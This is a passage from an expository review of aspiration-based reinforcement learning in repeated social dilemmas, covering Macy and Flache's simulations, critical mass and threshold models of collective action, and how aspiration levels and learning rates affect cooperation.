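Threats can also sustain many more patterns. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses some payoff and gives the other player a larger gain. The baseline game has this form, with a loss of 1, a gain of 3 and an extra point for everyone. Earlier work found four kinds of symmetric equilibrium among players who respond only to the last round: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use "equalizer" strategies, which fix the other player's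 average payoff whatever she does. Bush-Mosteller learners in the baseline game can't settle into alternating, because whoever cooperates alone gets 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate when her turn comes again.

This limitation arises because the learners reinforce single moves, not rules such as tit for tat. In *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024) studied other learning processes in repeated games where players can base their moves on a limited number of past rounds. They obtained a result resembling the folk theorem, with a wide range of possible payoffs.

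A learner's behaviour has little to do with strategy. Paired with someone who always defects, she never settles on defecting, although it is her best reply. She gets 1 or 0 in every round, both of which disappoint her, so she becomes less likely to repeat whatever she did last. If she learns slowly, her probability of cooperating, p, hovers around 0.41, where p² = (1 − p)²/2. Her cooperation lowers her own average payoff and raises her partner's to about 2.2 a round.

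The learner's disappointment could still deter a patient partner who understood it, even though she doesn't intend it as a threat. Permanent defection would earn him about 2.2 a round in the long run, less than the 3 he could get if both kept cooperating. A partner who is also a learner isn't deterred, because he doesn't foresee her disappointment.

### Does the concept only restate the aspiration level?

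A sceptic could say that self-reinforcing equilibrium explains very little. The modeller picks an aspiration level, and the equilibria are the outcomes whose payoffs exceed it for both players. The modeller can therefore account for either mutual cooperation or mutual defection by assuming that the players were satisfied with the payoff they received, R or P.

If the two players can have different aspiration levels, even exploitation can be the only self-reinforcing outcome. In the baseline game, suppose one player is satisfied with anything and the other only with more than 3.5. The only outcome that satisfies both is for the first to cooperate while the second defects. In *The Empirical Content of Adaptive Models*, Bendor, Diermeier and Ting (2002) criticised learning models of this general kind, with Macy's work among their examples. They concluded that at least two important types lack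 empirical content, and that letting aspirations adjust to experience doesn't solve the problem. As remedies, they proposed adding randomness, which can make the long-run pattern independent of where the players started, and letting players compare their payoffs with their peers', which greatly reduces the number of outcomes that can last.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any player satisfied with the mutual defection payoff, P, is also satisfied with the larger mutual cooperation payoff, R. So whenever mutual defection is self-reinforcing, mutual cooperation is too, even if the players' aspirations differ. No choice of aspiration levels can therefore make mutual defection, the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the only self-reinforcing equilibrium.

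A theory could also explain where aspirations come from. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, required aspirations to match the average payoffs that the players' own learning produces in the long run, and found that behaviour outside Nash equilibrium could still persist. In the baseline game, a requirement like this would tend to destabilise mutual defection. If two habitual defectors occasionally cooperate by mistake, their average payoff is slightly above 1, so the usual payoff of 1 falls short of their aspirations. For two habitual cooperators, mistakes pull the average slightly below 3, so the usual payoff of 3 is still just satisfying.

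*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) also relaxes Nash equilibrium, but without aspiration levels. It requires only that each player choose one of her k best replies to the others' choices. With k=1, this is Nash equilibrium without randomising. When each player has only two choices, k=2 allows every outcome, so the concept adds little, but it can be informative in larger games.

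Pradelski and Tarbush give the example of a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each receives the amount they ask for, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. The game has no Nash equilibrium unless players randomise. With k=2, the stable outcomes are that both ask for 20, or that one asks for 20 and the other for 19. People in experiments tended to ask for high amounts, though k has to be as large as 4 to cover much of what they did. Pradelski and Tarbush also provide an efficient test of whether a set of choices fits a given k, and a way to find the smallest such k. Aspiration-based models would be easier to judge if they came with a similar test.

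The best reply to the sceptic is that the learning model predicts how players behave before they settle, as well as where they could settle. In the baseline game, it predicts that slow learners will hover around 37% cooperation for a long time, whereas one-shot Nash equilibrium predicts none. It also predicts that if the aspiration level is raised from 2 to 3.5, this rate will rise to about 43%, but players will no longer be able to settle into cooperation for good. A researcher who fitted the aspiration level to one set of choices could check these predictions on another set.

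*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* fits the Bush-Mosteller rule to people's choices in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The rule fits better than a "directional" learning model, in which a player who raised her contribution and did well raises it again.

In experiments where people play with several neighbours at once, those who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours did too, while those who have just defected mostly ignore what their neighbours did. To compare reinforcement learning with alternatives, Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, simulated players with tendencies of this kind. The strength of the tendencies changed over time through imitating others, choosing the best response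 to the last round or reinforcement learning.

Best response always led to complete defection. Reinforcement learning with an aspiration level midway between P and R led to about 30% cooperation regardless of the network's shape, close to the level among people. It was also the only process to produce stable tendencies like those in the experiments. These learners adjusted several tendencies instead of one probability, so the 30% doesn't directly confirm the 0.366 of the two-player game. But cooperation rose with the aspiration level, to about 50% when aspirations were between R and T. When Cimini and Sánchez started aspirations between P and R and let them follow the players' payoffs, the average aspiration stayed in that range and cooperation settled around 20%.

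## Larger groups: thresholds and group size, 1989 to 1996

Two learners escape from poor outcomes when their choices happen to match several times in a row. In a larger group, more learners' choices have to match by chance at the same time. Macy published two articles in the *American Sociological Review*, in 1990 and 1991, on how large groups of learners might still escape. In 1996, he and Flache described how close ties between members can make this harder.

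### Why luck averages out

If N players choose at random, the probability that they all make the same choice is 2^(1−N), because the first player can choose either option and each of the others has an even chance of matching it. This is 0.5 for two players, 0.25 for three and about 0.002 for ten. Ten players would wait about 500 rounds on average for one unanimous round, and stochastic collusion requires several in a row.

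But a larger group may not need everyone to cooperate. Suppose each player makes one choice per round, plays it in the baseline game against every other member of the group, and learns from her average payoff. If a share f of the others cooperate, she gets 3f by cooperating and 1 + 3f by defecting. With an aspiration level of 2, a cooperator is satisfied when f is above two thirds, and a defector when f is above one third.

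| Share of the others who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Effect on learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1 | Below 2 | Both are disappointed |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Only defectors are satisfied |
| Above 2/3 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Both are satisfied |

A group of ten can therefore settle with eight cooperators and two defectors, because all ten are satisfied and nobody changes. Each cooperator has seven cooperators among her nine partners and gets about 2.33, while each defector gets about 3.67.

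Ten players choosing at random reach eight or more cooperators in about 5% of rounds, compared with 0.1% for all ten. In larger groups, even this looser requirement is rarely met. A group of 50 needs 34 cooperators, which random choice produces in fewer than 1% of rounds. A group of 100 needs 68, and the chance is about 0.02%. The chance falls because random differences between players average out in a large group, so the share who cooperate stays close to the average probability of cooperating.

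Learning also pulls that average down. If everyone in a very large group cooperates with the same probability p, and p is below one third, then:

expected change = (l/2) × [(1 − p)²(1 − 3p) − p²(2 − 3p)] = (l/2)(1 − 5p + 5p²)

This is zero at p = (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28, compared with 0.37 for two players. Slow learners in a group of 100 would stay near 0.28, and 68 of them would practically never cooperate in the same round.

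### When more people help

Large groups look hopeless in the example partly because each payoff depends on the share of members who cooperate. The sociologist Pamela Oliver warned about this kind of assumption in *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993), arguing that a model produces a group-size effect only if the modeller builds one in. Size is a handicap when payoffs depend on the share of cooperators, but an advantage when they depend on the number.

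Suppose a village needs five volunteers to keep a footpath open, and each resident volunteers with probability 0.3. With five residents, the chance of getting enough volunteers is about 0.2%. It rises to 15% with ten residents and 76% with twenty.

The argument goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who claimed in 1965 that self-interested people will not act together for a common benefit, and that large groups have the worst prospects. Everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and in a large group one person's help makes little noticeable difference. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, replied that the effect of size depends on whether the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. The footpath costs the same to clear however many people walk on it, a property economists call jointness of supply. A shared meal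 has little of it, because every extra guest needs another portion.

### Learners and the critical mass

Oliver and Gerald Marwell had also developed the theory of the critical mass, a core of early contributors large enough to draw in others. Centola (2013) describes the mechanism as a bandwagon. Early contributions make contributing more worthwhile for the next people, and a large population can end up supporting the cause.

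In that theory people weigh costs and benefits in advance. Macy's 1990 article, *Learning Theory and the Logic of Critical Mass*, replaced them with Bush-Mosteller learners, who respond only to past outcomes. He kept an S-shaped production function, which relates contributions to how much of the good the group gets. On such a curve, early contributions add little, middle ones add a lot, and late ones add little again. For example, on one such curve, raising the share of contributors from 45% to 55% adds 24% of the maximum benefit, while raising it from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90% adds about 3%.

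Macy varied the jointness of supply and the payoff when nobody contributes, which most models of collective action set to zero. He could then compare a group trying to escape misery with a group trying to improve on a comfortable position.

Oliver's account of the simulations gives the following sequence:

1. Nobody contributes, and the result is unpleasant. Members become less attached to doing nothing, and some try contributing.
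2. If jointness of supply is low, these attempts bring too little reward, and the members who made them give up.
3. If jointness is high, it is almost certain that at some point enough members will try at the same time to pass the threshold, where contributions start to pay.
4. Around the threshold, members switch at random between contributing and not contributing, so they share the costs.
5. As this goes on, the group divides into permanent contributors and permanent free riders.

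The division lasts because both sides are satisfied. The free riders do better than the contributors, but the contributors are well enough off, compared with where they began, to keep contributing. The group of ten described above could also split this way. Once more than two thirds of a player's partners cooperate, a chance defection can become a habit, just as cooperation can. A pair of learners in the baseline game can't support a free rider, because the partner who cooperates alone gets 0.

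It is hard to tell how much of this result comes from learning, because an S-shaped production function can produce a threshold with either learners or rational actors. Oliver and Marwell (2001), in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, complain that Macy did not compare the two under the same production function or report where on the curve his groups ended up. They think two other features of his model matter more than whether people look forward or back. His actors behave somewhat randomly, so several can happen to move together, and they dislike the starting point enough to experiment. Oliver and Marwell still call the work a major advance.

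### How one contributor can set off the rest

Macy's 1991 article in the same journal, *Chains of Cooperation*, dealt with groups whose members respond to how many others have already joined. It built on the model in sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

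Suppose ten neighbours are deciding whether to join a rent strike, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two strikers are then enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all ten have joined.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first neighbour still goes on strike, but everyone else is waiting for at least two strikers, so nobody else joins. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of strikers falls from ten to one. The chain also fails if nobody has a threshold of 0, even if everyone would readily join once someone else had started.

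Granovetter found a similar jump with a bell-shaped spread of thresholds. A tiny increase in the spread raised participation from about 6% of the group to nearly 100%. He thought the jump had a mathematical explanation but no practical one, which would make such collective action almost unpredictable. Oliver repeated the calculation in a spreadsheet and disagreed. A wider spread puts more people at a threshold of 0, eventually enough to trigger those with slightly higher thresholds. Someone who tracked the number of people at 0 could therefore predict the jump.

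Thresholds in Granovetter's model are fixed and people follow them exactly, whereas in Macy's they are probabilistic and people learn. At first almost nobody acts, because acting brings little reward. But the bad consequences of doing nothing build up until the group reaches a critical state in which some members no longer wait for anyone. A single chance contributor can then start a chain of contributions. A gap like the one among the neighbours need not be permanent, because the people stuck behind it are unhappy with waiting.

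A group needs much less luck to reach full cooperation when its members decide one after another than when they decide simultaneously. If ten people each cooperate with probability 0.3 and can't see what the others are doing, the chance that all ten cooperate in a given round is about six in a million. If instead one person has already started and each of the others joins with probability 0.9 once the person before her has joined, the chance that all ten cooperate is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Macy simulated both arrangements and compared the results with published ones for rational actors.

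Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, returned to Granovetter's puzzle that a small accident in a group's make-up can stop it from acting, despite a strong interest in doing so. They found that a little randomness in individual behaviour also makes the group less sensitive to such accidents, and so more predictable. This could happen in the rent strike, where a second striker of any kind would restart the chain after the change in one threshold. If each of the nine waiting neighbours has a 5% chance per round of joining on impulse, there is a 37% chance that at least one joins in the first round and about a 99% chance that at least one joins within ten rounds.

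Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman published a model in 1993 that is less encouraging about large groups. Its members do look ahead, but they have imperfect information, and each gets an equal share of the total payoff. A group can remain in the worse of two stable states until enough members happen to change at the same time, and then it moves suddenly to the better one. Oliver notes the resemblance to Macy's results. But the average wait for this shift grows exponentially with group size, so in a large group it may be too long to matter. When the two states are equally good, the group flips between near-unanimous cooperation and near-unanimous defection, whereas Macy's groups split permanently into contributors and free riders. Either pattern can produce an average cooperation rate of 50%.

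### When pairs reward each other instead of the group

Groups often try to solve the free-rider problem by rewarding members who contribute. But giving out rewards takes effort and benefits everyone, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Approval from colleagues seems like a way to encourage cooperation, because giving it takes little effort. The sociologist George Homans saw informal control as an exchange in which members give approval in return for compliance with the group's obligations. On this view, closely knit groups should have the most compliance, since their members have the most approval to offer.

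Flache and Macy's 1996 article, *The Weakness of Strong Ties*, reached the opposite conclusion. Earlier models had not allowed two members to trade approval with each other. When Flache and Macy let Bush-Mosteller learners do so, these exchanges developed more readily than cooperation across the whole group. In Oliver and Marwell's summary, members can become more interested in exchanging approval than in pressing each other to contribute.

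The reason may be that two people coordinate by chance far more often than ten do. In a team of ten whose members choose at random whether to work and whether to approve of each other, two particular members approve of each other in one round out of four, but all ten work in only about one round in a thousand. A pair is therefore likely to form a habit of mutual approval before the team forms a habit of working, and a team of ten contains 45 pairs. From then on, each member of the pair gets the other's approval whether she works or not, so approval no longer rewards work. Both are satisfied and have no reason to make their approval conditional again.

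Game theorists have since found a similar problem among rational actors, so simple learning is not the only cause. If the task is uncertain enough to make group-wide cooperation inefficient, rational members may also give up some of the common good for the sake of their private exchanges.

### Helping a group to move together

Oliver concludes that learners need a mechanism to synchronise their actions. A shared date could serve this purpose. Suppose each of ten residents tries helping with the footpath on one day in every ten, chosen at random. The chance that all ten pick the same day is one in a billion. An annual clean-up day would synchronise their attempts without making anyone more generous. This is only a proposal, and it assumes that people who learn purely from past payoffs will respond to a calendar.

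Letting people see who has already joined has better support, because Macy simulated it. The evidence on networks is more mixed. Flache and Macy's result suggests that a group might do better with fewer strong ties, because fewer pairs could then divert approval from the common task. But denser networks helped when Oliver and Marwell simulated groups of 400 in which an organiser tries to arrange an agreement. The two results are compatible if ties help when an organiser uses them to recruit people but hurt when they supply a reward that people can enjoy without contributing.

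A sparse network could also help by limiting how many people each learner has to match. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, learners on the 100-place grid behaved much like those on a random network with four neighbours each and those in a fully mixed group of five. Each learner had four partners in all three cases, which may matter more than the shape of the network or the size of the population. Even so, cooperation on the grid fell for about 20 rounds before levelling off. Because the simulated players also chose the wrong action by mistake 20% of the time, the experiment couldn't show whether a network helps learners lock into cooperation permanently.

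### People in groups of three or more

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that group size is an obstacle to cooperation. Colman and colleagues, who found that pairs of players slowly learned to reward each other without knowing the payoffs, also ran this kind of game with larger groups. The players form a circle, and each player's choice rewards or punishes the next.

In theory, the number of players has a curious effect. If everyone follows the simpleton's rule of repeating after a reward and switching after a punishment, groups of 4, 8, 16 and so on always end up cooperating, as pairs do. With four players, of whom only the first defects, the choices run as follows (C for cooperate, D for defect):

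| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | C | C | C | C |

An odd-sized group reaches cooperation only if all its players make the same choice in the first round. The probability of this is 2^(1−N), as given earlier, which is one in four for three players and one in sixteen for five. A group of six reaches cooperation from only 4 of its 64 possible starting positions.

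Colman and colleagues found that people in the larger groups rarely learned to cooperate. In their first experiment, only the pairs improved. In three further experiments, the researchers told players that they were interacting and let them communicate, still without revealing the payoffs, and cooperation remained rare.

Their simulations suggest that people follow the simpleton's rule only loosely, and stray from it less often after a reward than after a punishment. Straying would hurt larger groups more. Suppose everyone is cooperating and one player slips, but all players otherwise follow the rule. A pair returns to full cooperation in two rounds and a group of four in four rounds, but a group of three never recovers unless another slip happens to help.

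Unlike contributing to a public good, cooperating in the circle game doesn't reduce a player's own payoff, and it benefits only one other person. In a typical public goods experiment with four players, each dollar contributed pays every player 40 cents, so the contributor loses 60 cents. The circle game therefore tests whether groups can coordinate blindly when there is no temptation to free ride, and people found even this hard.

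Köke and colleagues studied a repeated four-person Prisoner's Dilemma, which does include the temptation to defect, and added a risk of random damage. In one version, cooperation makes damage less likely, and in the other it makes the damage smaller. People cooperated more, and more steadily, when cooperation made damage less likely.

The players also adjusted much as the law of effect predicts. After damage, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation, and cooperators were less likely to keep cooperating. When no damage occurred, both tended to repeat their choice.

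This pattern could explain the difference between the two versions. Suppose damage occurs in half of all rounds, and full cooperation could either reduce its frequency to one round in ten or reduce its size by four fifths. In the first case, cooperators have a good experience in nine rounds out of ten. In the second, they still suffer some damage in half of all rounds, and if even small losses disappoint them, each one weakens their habit of cooperating. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a player who cared only about averages would have no reason to treat them differently.

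## Aspiration levels, fear and greed, 2002

In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2002), Macy and Flache returned from groups to pairs and studied how the outcome depends on the learners' aspirations. They mainly found that stochastic collusion works only within a certain range of aspirations. Mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy learners who want too much, while those who want too little may settle for something worse. Within that range, pairs near either end can take far longer to settle than pairs in the middle.

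Flache and Macy simulated all three social dilemmas with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, ranked as each game requires. Their standard aspiration level was 2, the average payoff of inexperienced players who choose at random.

### The edges of the window

The upper edge is R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. With an aspiration level of 3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the temptation payoff of 4 satisfies a player, and only one player can get it in any round. The pair may cooperate for a few rounds by chance, but each of those rounds makes them less likely to cooperate again. In the Stag Hunt, R is 4, the highest payoff in the game, so a learner who wants more than R finds every outcome disappointing.

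The lower edge is the maximin, which is 1 in all three games. Below it, mutual cooperation still satisfies both players, but so do poorer outcomes that are easier to reach. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma aspire to 0.5. Defecting always satisfies a player, because the payoff is either 4 or 1, while cooperating satisfies her only if her partner cooperates too. If both start with the same probability of cooperating, the average drift is towards mutual defection unless that probability is 1. A pair can still lock into cooperation, but they have to be lucky early, before defecting becomes a habit.

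In Chicken, low aspirations let one player settle into cooperating while the other defects. Players who choose at random produce such one-sided outcomes twice as often as mutual cooperation.

Between the edges, learners can settle only into mutual cooperation. How soon they get there depends on how dissatisfied they are along the way.

### Too little dissatisfaction and too much

Macy and Flache ran each game 1,000 times with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and recorded the lock-in rate, the share of runs that settled in mutual cooperation within 250 rounds. They tested an aspiration level in the middle of the window and two close to the edges of the Prisoner's Dilemma window.

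| Game | Lock-in rate at A = 1.05 | Lock-in rate at A = 2 | Lock-in rate at A = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | About 0.14 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Chicken | About 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | No fall from 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 runs, chance would rarely move a rate by more than about 0.03, so the differences between the games are too large to be accidents. But the rates measure speed. Given the proof by Izquierdo and colleagues that learners inside the window get there eventually, a rate of 0 means only that no pair did so in 250 rounds. (What it takes for a run to count as "locked in" also turned out to be less obvious than it looks.)

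The stimuli in the Prisoner's Dilemma explain why the rate drops on both sides.

| Aspiration level | T = 4 | R = 3 | P = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +1 | +0.66 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2.95 | +0.36 | +0.02 | −0.66 | −1 |

At an aspiration level of 1.05, mutual defection dissatisfies players only slightly. Two players who almost always defect need about 82 consecutive rounds of it before each is as likely to cooperate as not, compared with three rounds at an aspiration level of 2. This slow shift toward cooperation is also easily interrupted, because a player who defects against a cooperator receives the full stimulus of 1, which halves her probability of cooperating.

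At an aspiration level of 2.95, the players leave mutual defection quickly, but mutual cooperation barely satisfies them. Each round of mutual cooperation removes less than 1% of the remaining probability of defecting, so the habit never gets strong enough to last. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9, the chance that they never defect again is 44% at an aspiration level of 2 but less than one in a billion at 2.95.

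The same calculation that gave the balance point of 0.366 works for any aspiration level between 1 and 3. For two equal learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with G as the largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level:

expected change = (l/G)(1 − p)[(A − 1)(1 − p)² − (A + 1)p²]

This is zero when p/(1 − p) equals the square root of (A − 1)/(A + 1), which puts the balance point at about 0.14 for an aspiration level of 1.05, 0.37 for 2 and 0.41 for 2.95. Learners with higher aspirations therefore cooperate more often while unsettled, even as their chance of settling falls toward zero. A researcher who measured only average cooperation in a short experiment could easily conclude that high aspirations are good for cooperation.

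Aspirations also matter for players who don't use Bush-Mosteller learning. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) analyses a population whose members change their choice based on how their payoff compares with an aspiration level, without building up habits. It reports that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then depends nonlinearly on the aspiration level, with some abrupt changes, whereas players who imitate each other end up defecting.

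### Fear alone, greed alone, and both together

All three games use the same four payoffs, so at an aspiration level of 2 they also share the same four stimuli. The games differ in which outcome produces which stimulus. The next table shows a player's probability of cooperating after one round if she starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
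|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Both defect | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| She cooperates, partner defects | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| She defects, partner cooperates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Greed makes players less likely to settle into mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of 4 and mutual cooperation only 3, so successful defection strengthens the tendency to defect twice as much as mutual cooperation strengthens the tendency to cooperate. The Stag Hunt has no greed, and mutual cooperation is its most satisfying outcome. When both players are equally likely to cooperate or defect, they have about an 8% chance of cooperating in every round from then on in the Stag Hunt, but only 0.8% in the other two games.

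Fear slows the escape from mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, mutual defection gives each player 1, which is mildly disappointing, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0. In Chicken these payoffs are swapped, so mutual defection pushes both players strongly towards cooperation, and cooperating alone is less discouraging. Chicken players therefore return sooner to a middling probability of cooperating after a failed run and can try again.

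The Prisoner's Dilemma has the lowest lock-in rate because players are slow to escape mutual defection and cooperation is fragile once they reach it. Fear alone is a smaller obstacle than greed alone because, at an aspiration level of 2, even mild disappointment moves players out of mutual defection within a few rounds. Sustaining cooperation is harder than escaping defection, and cooperation lasts more easily in the Stag Hunt.

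At an aspiration level of 1.05, mutual defection is now almost tolerable in the Stag Hunt as well, which could make fear matter more. A single lucky round still helps cooperation more in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players' probabilities of cooperating have fallen to 0.1, and they then happen to cooperate together. In the Stag Hunt, each probability rises to 0.55, and the chance that they cooperate in every later round is about 11%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each rises to only 0.40, and the chance is below 1%.

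In Chicken with an aspiration level of 1.05, the tolerable outcome is being exploited, which gives a payoff of 1. A player who has been cooperating with a habitual defector is still more likely than not to try defecting within 14 rounds. Both players then get 0, which disappoints them enough to make them more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who tries cooperating alone gets 0, her partner gets 4, and both become more inclined to defect.

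The comparison at 2.95 favors the Stag Hunt because its R is 4 instead of 3. That puts 2.95 well inside the Stag Hunt's window but just under the upper edge in the other games. At 3.95, mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt would produce a stimulus of only about 0.01, so its players would have the same difficulty. Even at 2.95, the Stag Hunt's rate falls from 1.0 to 0.64, and Flache and Macy conclude that fear can hinder cooperation without greed if high aspirations make players hard to satisfy.

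Lindenberg's framing theory predicts the same ranking of the games for different reasons. As Flache and Macy read it, the temptation to cheat is weakest in the Stag Hunt, and players in Chicken have the most to lose if the relationship collapses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation is strong and players have less to lose. The ranking therefore doesn't help decide between the learning and framing explanations.

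### When aspirations follow experience

People respond less to a stimulus as it becomes familiar, which psychologists call habituation. A pay rise that delighted someone in January, for example, may seem normal by June. To add habituation to the model, Flache and Macy let each player's aspiration level drift towards the average of recent payoffs. They kept the starting conditions of the earlier simulations and ran the new ones for 500 rounds.

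Cooperation still formed in all three games, but it soon broke down. Cooperative spells were shorter in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Chicken or the Stag Hunt, and statistical tests confirmed the difference.

Rising aspirations can keep cooperation from becoming a complete habit. Suppose two players in the baseline game each start with even odds of cooperating, and their aspiration levels move a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. If they cooperate round after round, their aspirations climb from 2 towards 3, and a payoff of 3 becomes less satisfying. With fixed aspirations, each player's probability of defecting would shrink towards zero. Here the satisfaction fades first, and the probability levels off at about 0.06. From then on, each round has about a one in nine chance that at least one player defects, however long the pair has cooperated.

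When one player slips and defects, the other is more disappointed than they would have been at the start, because they expected almost 3 and got 0. If both then defect, their payoff of 1 is at first disappointing enough to push them to try cooperating again. But if mutual defection lasts, their aspirations sink towards 1 and they come to tolerate it. Flache and Macy describe players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as temporarily immune to the low payoff of mutual defection.

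Chicken showed no stable periods of mutual defection, which Flache and Macy attribute to its heavy punishment for defecting together. The payoff to a lone cooperator probably also contributes. A player who has become used to 0 in Chicken and tries cooperating once gets 1, which is better than expected, while a player used to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does the same gets 0.

Low aspirations also help players recover cooperation. A chance round of mutual cooperation gives players who aspire to 1 a stimulus of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for players who aspire to 2. Pairs can therefore return to cooperation even after a long bad spell, whereas framing theory rules out recovery past some point. Flache and Macy add that the learners recover only if they learn fast enough, and call for laboratory experiments that vary the rates of learning and habituation. Without such experiments, a pair's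 failure to recover could be evidence for framing or simply for slow learning.

### Models in which cooperation survives

Other models with changing aspirations are more favorable to cooperation. *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1996; usually cited in its 1998 journal version as Karandikar and colleagues) studies two satisficing players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player changes her action only if her last payoff fell short of her aspiration, and a larger shortfall makes a change more likely. Aspirations follow experience, and occasional random shocks raise or lower them. According to Ray's annotated list of his papers, *Aspirations and Behavioral*, both players must ultimately cooperate most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and shocks are rare enough.

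Bendor and colleagues had already found in 1994 that mutual cooperation is always a possible long-run outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma if aspirations match long-run average payoffs. An occasional defection doesn't end the cooperation for good. As in the baseline game, a one-sided defection makes both players more inclined to defect. But once both defect, each gets 1 while still aspiring to nearly 3, and the disappointment pushes them back towards cooperation.

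Flache and Macy's habituating learners can go through the same steps, but whether mutual defection leads them back to cooperation depends largely on how fast their aspirations change. If aspirations are still near 3 when both players defect, the disappointment is strong enough to keep pushing the pair out of mutual defection, but if aspirations have already fallen towards 1, it is too weak.

Cooperation also takes hold more firmly when aspirations adapt slowly. In the worked example, aspirations moved a tenth of the way towards each payoff, and the probability of defecting stopped falling at about 0.06. If they moved only a hundredth of the way, an unbroken run of cooperation would push that probability below one in a billion before the rewards faded.

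Bendor and colleagues cite psychological evidence that aspirations adapt more slowly than actions do. Their later paper, *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998), also allows for players who inherit their aspirations from the people around them. Both ideas favour slow change in aspirations. But with a learning rate of 0.5, a drift of a tenth per round is also slower than the change in actions, and it is still fast enough to unsettle cooperation. The evidence would therefore have to establish how slowly aspirations adapt.

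The models also differ in inertia, a bias towards repeating the most recent action. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the models behind the hopeful results assume inertia and Macy and Flache's does not, so those results don't carry over to it. In Ray and colleagues' model, two players who both cooperate and are satisfied are certain to cooperate again in the next round. Two Bush-Mosteller learners who each start with a 50% chance of cooperating, and both cooperate once, have only a 39% chance of both doing so again. They need a long run of mutual cooperation before it is secure.

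The remaining difference is that some of the models include rare shocks. Without shocks, almost any pattern of play could last if the players' aspirations exactly equaled its payoffs, because the players would never be disappointed. Theorists add shocks to find out which patterns survive a disturbance. In the 1994 model, a player occasionally forgets what she has learned and starts again with random habits. In the model of Ray and colleagues, the shock changes the player's aspiration. Macy and Flache's model has no such shocks, and all its randomness comes from the players' own choice probabilities.

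In some models of this family, cooperation is not the only stable outcome. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) divides play into long rounds, each containing many repetitions of the game. Aspirations stay fixed within a round, then move towards the average payoff before the next. A pair of actions can last if it gives each player more than she could guarantee alone and no other outcome would benefit one player without harming the other. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets both conditions.

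But some Nash equilibria can also last, roughly those in which a player who departs does not hurt the other. Mutual defection is one, because a player who departs from it lowers her own payoff to 0 and raises her partner's to 4. Each kind of outcome attracts players from a substantial range of starting aspirations, so two pairs playing the same game by the same rule can end up differently. The shocks may explain why Ray and colleagues found cooperation most of the time. When shocks hit aspirations directly, two players who have settled for a payoff of 1 will sometimes want more.

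All of these results also depend on the same two players meeting repeatedly. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996) modeled a large population whose members adapt their aspirations and switch actions more often the more dissatisfied they are. If they respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a constant share of less than half the population cooperates in every period. Bendor and colleagues had explained why large populations might cooperate less. When a player defects against a regular partner, he is disappointed, and his reaction soon lowers her payoff. If she meets a new partner every time, she keeps the gain, and his reaction affects someone else.

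## Learning rates and the power law of learning, 2002

Two learners with moderate aspirations can settle only into mutual cooperation, but how long they take depends heavily on how fast they learn. Macy and Flache call the obstacle coordination complexity, the number of matching moves the players must happen to make together before they can escape the self-correcting equilibrium. This number grows quickly as the learning rate falls.

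### How many moves have to match

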